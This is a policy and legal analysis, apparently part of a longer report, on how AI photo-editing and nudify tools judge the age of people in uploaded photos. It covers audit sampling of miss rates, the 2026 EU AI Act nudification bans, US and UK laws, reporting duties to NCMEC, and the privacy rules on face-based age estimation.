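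Outsiders would also have to trust that the test copy matches the public product. An independent tester could compare the two on harmless requests, but matching results wouldn't prove that both handle forbidden requests the same way. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, which the operators of a nudify service are unlikely to offer.

Researchers can also examine some models without generating any pictures. Mai and colleagues describe a method that feeds random noise through an image model fitted with an add-on, a small file that adapts the model to a particular kind of picture. A classifier then predicts from the model's internal responses whether the add-on specializes in CSAM. Another method measures how well a model reconstructs pictures of things it should not be able to generate, and checks for unusual results.

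These methods could help a website screen the models people upload, but they can't show whether an editing tool has a working age check. A general-purpose model might pass because it doesn't specialize in abuse, and the product built on it could still turn a child's photo into a nude image.

### Auditing a developer's logs

An approved body could examine a company's records of real requests. These cover poor-quality screenshots, ambiguous requests and users who try again after a refusal, all of which the other substitutes have to imitate. If the records include the age estimate and the reason for each decision, the body could also check whether the tool applied its own rules.

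A company can't calculate its miss rate from a log of refusals alone. If it refused 10,000 edits of children's photos, it might have caught nearly all such requests or only half of them, because any request in which it mistook a child for an adult would be among those it allowed. School incidents don't give the miss rate either, since they reveal successful edits but not refusals.

The auditor should therefore draw a random sample from all uploads, whether or not the tool refused the edit, and have trained people judge the ages without seeing the software's results. If 5% of uploads show minors, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200. If the tool had recognized 188 of them, its miss rate would be 6%, with a plausible range of about 3.5% to 10%. The auditor could also examine a separate sample of sexualizing requests, which are the most important cases but may be rare in the random sample.

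The reviewers would still judge apparent age in most cases, so they could make the same mistake as the software about a 17-year-old who looks 22. They would also need access to users' private photos. A company that deletes uploads promptly protects its users' privacy but leaves the auditor with nothing to check, so it would have to keep a small random sample securely for a short time. Some of the allowed edits could be illegal images, so only a body with legal permission to handle them should do this work.

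The yearly independent audits that X and xAI promised the Canadian Commissioner could include such a sample, though there is no public sign that they will. An auditor would also need to confirm that the company had supplied complete records, for instance by sending harmless test requests and checking that they appear in the log. ClothOff's operators would be very unlikely to agree to this.

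## What the law asks of the tool

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed several laws aimed at tools that undress people in photos, or at the pictures those tools produce. None of the four laws in the table requires a company to estimate the age of the person in an uploaded photo. But a company that wants to make intimate images of consenting adults has to reject photos of children, which in practice means judging age.

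| Law | What triggers it | Does the provider have to judge age? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | A tool is meant to make CSAM or intimate images without consent, or foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | Only if it offers intimate images of consenting adults |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | A service lets users nudify an identifiable person | No |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Someone creates, possesses or distributes an image generator intended for CSAM | No, but the offence concerns only images of children |
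| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Someone publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent | No |

### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

One prohibition covers AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It applies whatever the person's age, because a "natural person" is any human being. The other prohibition covers CSAM as defined in a 2011 EU directive. Consent is no defence, and the prohibition isn't limited to identifiable people. The directive's definition also includes "any person appearing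 to be a child", so apparent age matters legally, independently of actual age.

A provider breaks either prohibition by offering a tool whose intended purpose is to make such material. ClothOff, which advertises that it can "undress anyone", would have trouble arguing that it has another purpose. A general photo editor is covered if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and the forbidden result is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification. A one-off result wouldn't be enough. But after people used Grok to undress others in photos, no provider of an image editor could plausibly call that result unforeseeable.

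The rule is narrower for "deployers", the people and businesses that use an AI system. They break it only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so an accidental result doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional reasons. If a pupil uses a tool to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the ban therefore applies to the company that supplied the tool, and the pupil's conduct is a matter for the criminal law.

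### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controls on prompts and outputs, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report it. The list doesn't include an age check on the uploaded photo, but it isn't exhaustive, and "content classification" is broad enough to include one.

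Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden result. The text sets no maximum miss rate, but the word "demonstrably" should make it harder for a service to rely on a claim that abuse is "technically impossible" if it publishes no tests. The provider must also account for foreseeable ways around its safeguards and correct observed or reported misuse. For providers that keep control of their system, such as through a website, this could include monitoring and reporting misuse.

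A universal refusal looks like the simplest way to comply, since it satisfies both prohibitions without an age estimate. Compliance is harder for a service intended for adult nudity. Under the preamble, it should have means for "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person depicted. A checkbox where the user declares that everyone has agreed is unlikely to qualify. The service must also reject photos of children, whose consent makes no difference. The European rules come closest to requiring an age judgment here, although the service could base it on identity documents and proof of when the photo was taken.

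Age also matters when the upload is already sexual. Under the consent ban, changing the background or brightness of an existing nude picture doesn't count as "manipulation", as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. The regulation doesn't extend this exemption to the ban on CSAM, so a tool can lawfully brighten a nude photo of an adult but has no such exemption for an abuse image of a child.

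### Guidance and enforcement

Companies had to comply before they had final guidance on what "adequate" means. The Commission published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices don't cover the new bans.

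Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, and it applied nine months later. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, says the bans "were rushed" and that legislators should have used the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. The analysis objects to the process but accepts that the bans are meant to address real harms. Still, a slower process might have produced a clearer standard for safeguards.

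National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Cuatrecasas explains that the AI Office alone supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both categories. A small nudify website that runs on somebody else's model would normally fall to a national authority, which would first have to find the site's operators.

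Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher figure, so one with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a nudify service with sales of €5 million a year would risk at most €350,000, which may not be enough to outweigh its profits. An order to take the tool off the market would probably hurt the service more.

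The Brussels Times reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. One question was how they stop minors from downloading illegal apps, which concerns the user's age rather than the age of the person pictured.

### Swimwear is mostly outside the ban

The consent ban covers the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these, and it gives try-on applications as an example of a lawful use. A shop can therefore keep showing swimwear on its 20-year-old models.

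The same limit means a tool could put a clothed 14-year-old in a bikini without breaking the consent ban. The image also wouldn't be CSAM under the 2011 directive unless it showed sexually explicit conduct or, for primarily sexual purposes, the child's sexual organs. Many of the Grok images counted earlier showed people in bikinis or underwear, so they might well fall outside both prohibitions.

Other countries' CSAM laws also depend on the details of the picture. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales an indecent image can be a photorealistic depiction of an erotic pose, so a picture of a child in swimwear could be illegal because of her pose. American federal law requires "sexually explicit conduct", which includes a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area but would not normally cover an ordinary beach picture.

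A company that refuses swimwear edits of children, as the decision table proposed, therefore goes further than these laws clearly require. If it sells the same edit to clothing shops, it also needs an age check to know which photos to refuse. I think this is the strongest practical reason for a general image editor to estimate age, because it can ban nudity outright but usually can't do the same for swimwear.

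### Banning the function or the purpose

As Mai and colleagues describe it, Minnesota's HF 1606 forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image of an "identifiable individual", whether adult or minor. They also may not nudify images for users or advertise such a service. A company whose service performs this function breaks the law regardless of its intentions.

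The law's exception covers tools that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". This protects traditional photo-editing software, in which an artist could paint a nude body by hand. It probably doesn't protect an editor that undresses someone in response to a typed sentence, and it certainly shouldn't protect one that needs only an upload and a click.

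For a general-purpose editor, Minnesota's approach could be stricter than the EU's. A European provider can argue that its safeguards were reasonable and adequate even though one image got through. Minnesota's exception depends on the user's skill, not the quality of the provider's filters. A court may still have to decide whether a company "allows" an edit it seriously tried to prevent.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator", meaning a program or service intended for making child sexual abuse images. The offence does not cover a tool merely because it can make them. A company that makes a general photo editor with no age check would therefore not commit this offence just because someone used the editor to undress a child in a photo.

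Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM. Tennessee similarly criminalizes knowingly producing, possessing or distributing tools designed for it. The Texas wording is especially narrow because an operator could point to any adult customers as evidence that CSAM was not its only aim, and most nudify services have many adult customers.

Proving purpose is difficult even under a broader test. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under these laws that could guide future cases. They expect prosecutors to rely on how somebody advertised a tool, where it circulated, and any prompts or filenames on a seized device. A notice that "processing of minors is impossible" would help a nudify service's defence, whether or not it was true. Test results or complaint records showing that the operators knew the notice was false would weaken that defence.

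The British act closes part of this gap with a separate offence covering tools that generate intimate images without consent. A service that advertises undressing people can't avoid that offence by saying it only undresses adults. The British regulator can also enforce the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires search engines and services where users share content to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering CSAM and NCII. These services must also act to take such material down once they know about it. These duties cover what users see on a platform such as X, but they are less useful against an editing tool that delivers each picture privately.

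### Acting after publication

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It does not criminalize making or possessing such an image of an adult. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

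The law sets no rules for how an editing tool handles uploaded photos. If a boy has a nude picture made of a classmate and keeps it on his phone, there is nothing for a platform to remove. Once he posts it, she can demand its removal without having to show which tool made it or whether the tool classified her as an adult. This is valuable, but the platform has 48 hours to remove the picture, which is long enough for it to spread through a school.

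Government lawyers have also used older laws against the tools themselves. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets him treat breaches of other laws as unlawful business practices, and the suit relies on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and child pornography. Only the child pornography claims require him to show that a picture depicts a minor. One of the companies, Briver LLC, settled in 2025 for $100,000 and a permanent ban on running such websites.

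In 2026 he targeted the distributors instead, demanding that Apple and Google remove 13 apps. The advantage is that both companies are easy to locate and have something to lose.

### Offences, penalties and reports that depend on age

Even when a tool must refuse an edit regardless of the age of the person in the photo, that person's age affects the penalty the user faces. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing an intimate fake carries up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult and up to three if it depicts a minor. Under federal child pornography law, someone who alters a picture of an identifiable minor to show sexually explicit conduct, and distributes it or intends to, faces up to 15 years.

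Age also determines whether making the picture is a federal crime. According to Mai and colleagues, the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that free speech protections cover images made entirely by computer, unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. An edited photo of a real child can fall within the second exception because the child is recognizable. This distinguishes a tool that edits uploads from one that generates people from text.

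A court can consider birth dates and other evidence when deciding whether a picture shows a child, but sometimes the picture alone is enough. England's Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a realistic fake as showing a child if "the predominant impression conveyed is that the person shown is a child", even if some of the physical features are those of an adult. An adult body is therefore not an automatic defence when an app joins a 14-year-old's face to it. An output check could sensibly apply the same rule.

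American providers must also report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. They have no equivalent duty for intimate images of adults. A company that blocks a nude edit therefore still has to ask whether the photo showed a child, even though it would refuse the edit either way.

A company must report a violation only once it knows of one, and the statute expressly does not require companies to monitor users or search for violations. An American provider can comply with the reporting rule without ever checking ages. The rule might slightly discourage checks, because a company that doesn't look will have less to report. A rule that requires safeguards, such as the EU's, avoids this incentive.

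The law is less clear about what a company must report when its check prevents an abusive picture from being made. Attempting some of these offences is itself a crime, and the statute also permits companies to report violations that appear planned or imminent. The grounds for a report would be strong if a user bluntly asked to undress someone who is plainly eight years old, and weak if the request mentioned no age and the software estimated the person's age at 17.6.

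### An adult's childhood photo

The federal definition of an "identifiable minor" includes a recognizable person "whose image as a minor was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" a picture. A 30-year-old woman therefore counts as an identifiable minor if someone edits a photo of her at 13 to make it sexually explicit.

The same definition separately covers anyone who was under 18 when the picture was created or altered. A person therefore qualifies if they were a minor either when the original photo was taken or when it was edited. An editing tool normally has only the date of the edit. To estimate whether the person was a minor in the original photo, it has only their apparent age and any date stored in the file.

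This supports the earlier proposal to base refusals on the age shown in the photo, not the user's verified age. The definition doesn't make ordinary repairs to a childhood photo illegal, because they don't make the picture sexually explicit.

### The privacy objection

Checking ages at upload means that software analyses the faces of people who may not have agreed to it or even know the tool exists, such as a classmate in a school portrait or strangers in the background of a holiday photo. If the tool checks every upload, nearly all the people it analyses will be in harmless pictures, and it will wrongly label some adults as children.

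The usual reply is that the analysis takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require the company to identify anyone or keep anything. An editing tool already has to process the face to edit the photo. Estimating an age adds a new inference about the person but doesn't require another picture of them.

I find this reply mostly convincing, and a company can strengthen it by not checking every upload. Under the decision table, age doesn't affect whether the tool can add a new background or a winter coat, so it can skip the age estimate for those edits. If the tool refuses nudity for everyone, it needs the estimate for most nudity requests only to decide whether to involve a reviewer. A universal refusal is therefore better for privacy as well as safety.

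The promise to store nothing is harder to keep, because an American company that reports to NCMEC must preserve the contents of the report for a year, and an auditor needs a sample of real uploads to measure the miss rate. Both are good reasons to keep some pictures, but the company should disclose that it does so and keep them apart from the data it uses to train its models or sell advertising.

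### When age estimation is biometric processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes especially strict rules on biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Estimating that somebody looks 15 doesn't identify them. In their 2020 guidelines on video cameras, European regulators applied this distinction to a shop whose camera system classifies customers by age and sex to choose advertisements. They concluded that the strict rules do not apply if the system creates no template for recognizing individuals.

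UK law uses the same wording, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, also applies the special rules only when the purpose is to identify someone. Face analysis that only estimates age should therefore fall outside the strictest rules in both places.

Some age estimators first reduce a face to a few hundred numbers, and similar numbers can be used to recognize people. The company is only estimating age if it discards the numbers afterward, but keeping them to spot the same child in later uploads is identification. Comparing a photo with the user's live selfie, which a service might do to confirm consent, is also identification. An exception for adults could therefore require far more sensitive data than refusing everyone.

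Even outside the strict rules, a face photo is personal data, and the company needs a legal basis for analysing it. That basis can be consent, but the GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests outweigh it, with special attention to children. The check mainly serves the child in the photo, so the balance is unusually favourable to the company. The analysis must still be necessary, and it would be hard to justify estimating everyone's age when the requested edit is a new background.

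No European guidance seems to deal specifically with screening uploaded photos of real children. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, refers to a statement on age assurance that it adopted in February 2025 and says it plans further guidance. Age assurance normally means checking the age of a service's own users, who are present and can be told about the check, while the people in uploaded photos usually can't be told.

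The AI Act adds a complication because its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, includes data that doesn't allow identification. Its preamble lists age as one of the categories a "biometric categorisation" system might sort people into. Some of these systems count as high-risk, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. The Act makes an exception for a function that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. An age check inside a photo editor is clearly ancillary, but whether it is strictly necessary in that sense is debatable.

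Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had posted photos of him there. He sued its owner, Meta, under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting certain face data. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against him because the numerical "face signatures" that Meta had created from the photos could not identify him. By the same reasoning, a check that estimates a person's age and keeps nothing that could identify them would have a good defence, although the case concerned photo tagging rather than age, and other courts may read the law differently.
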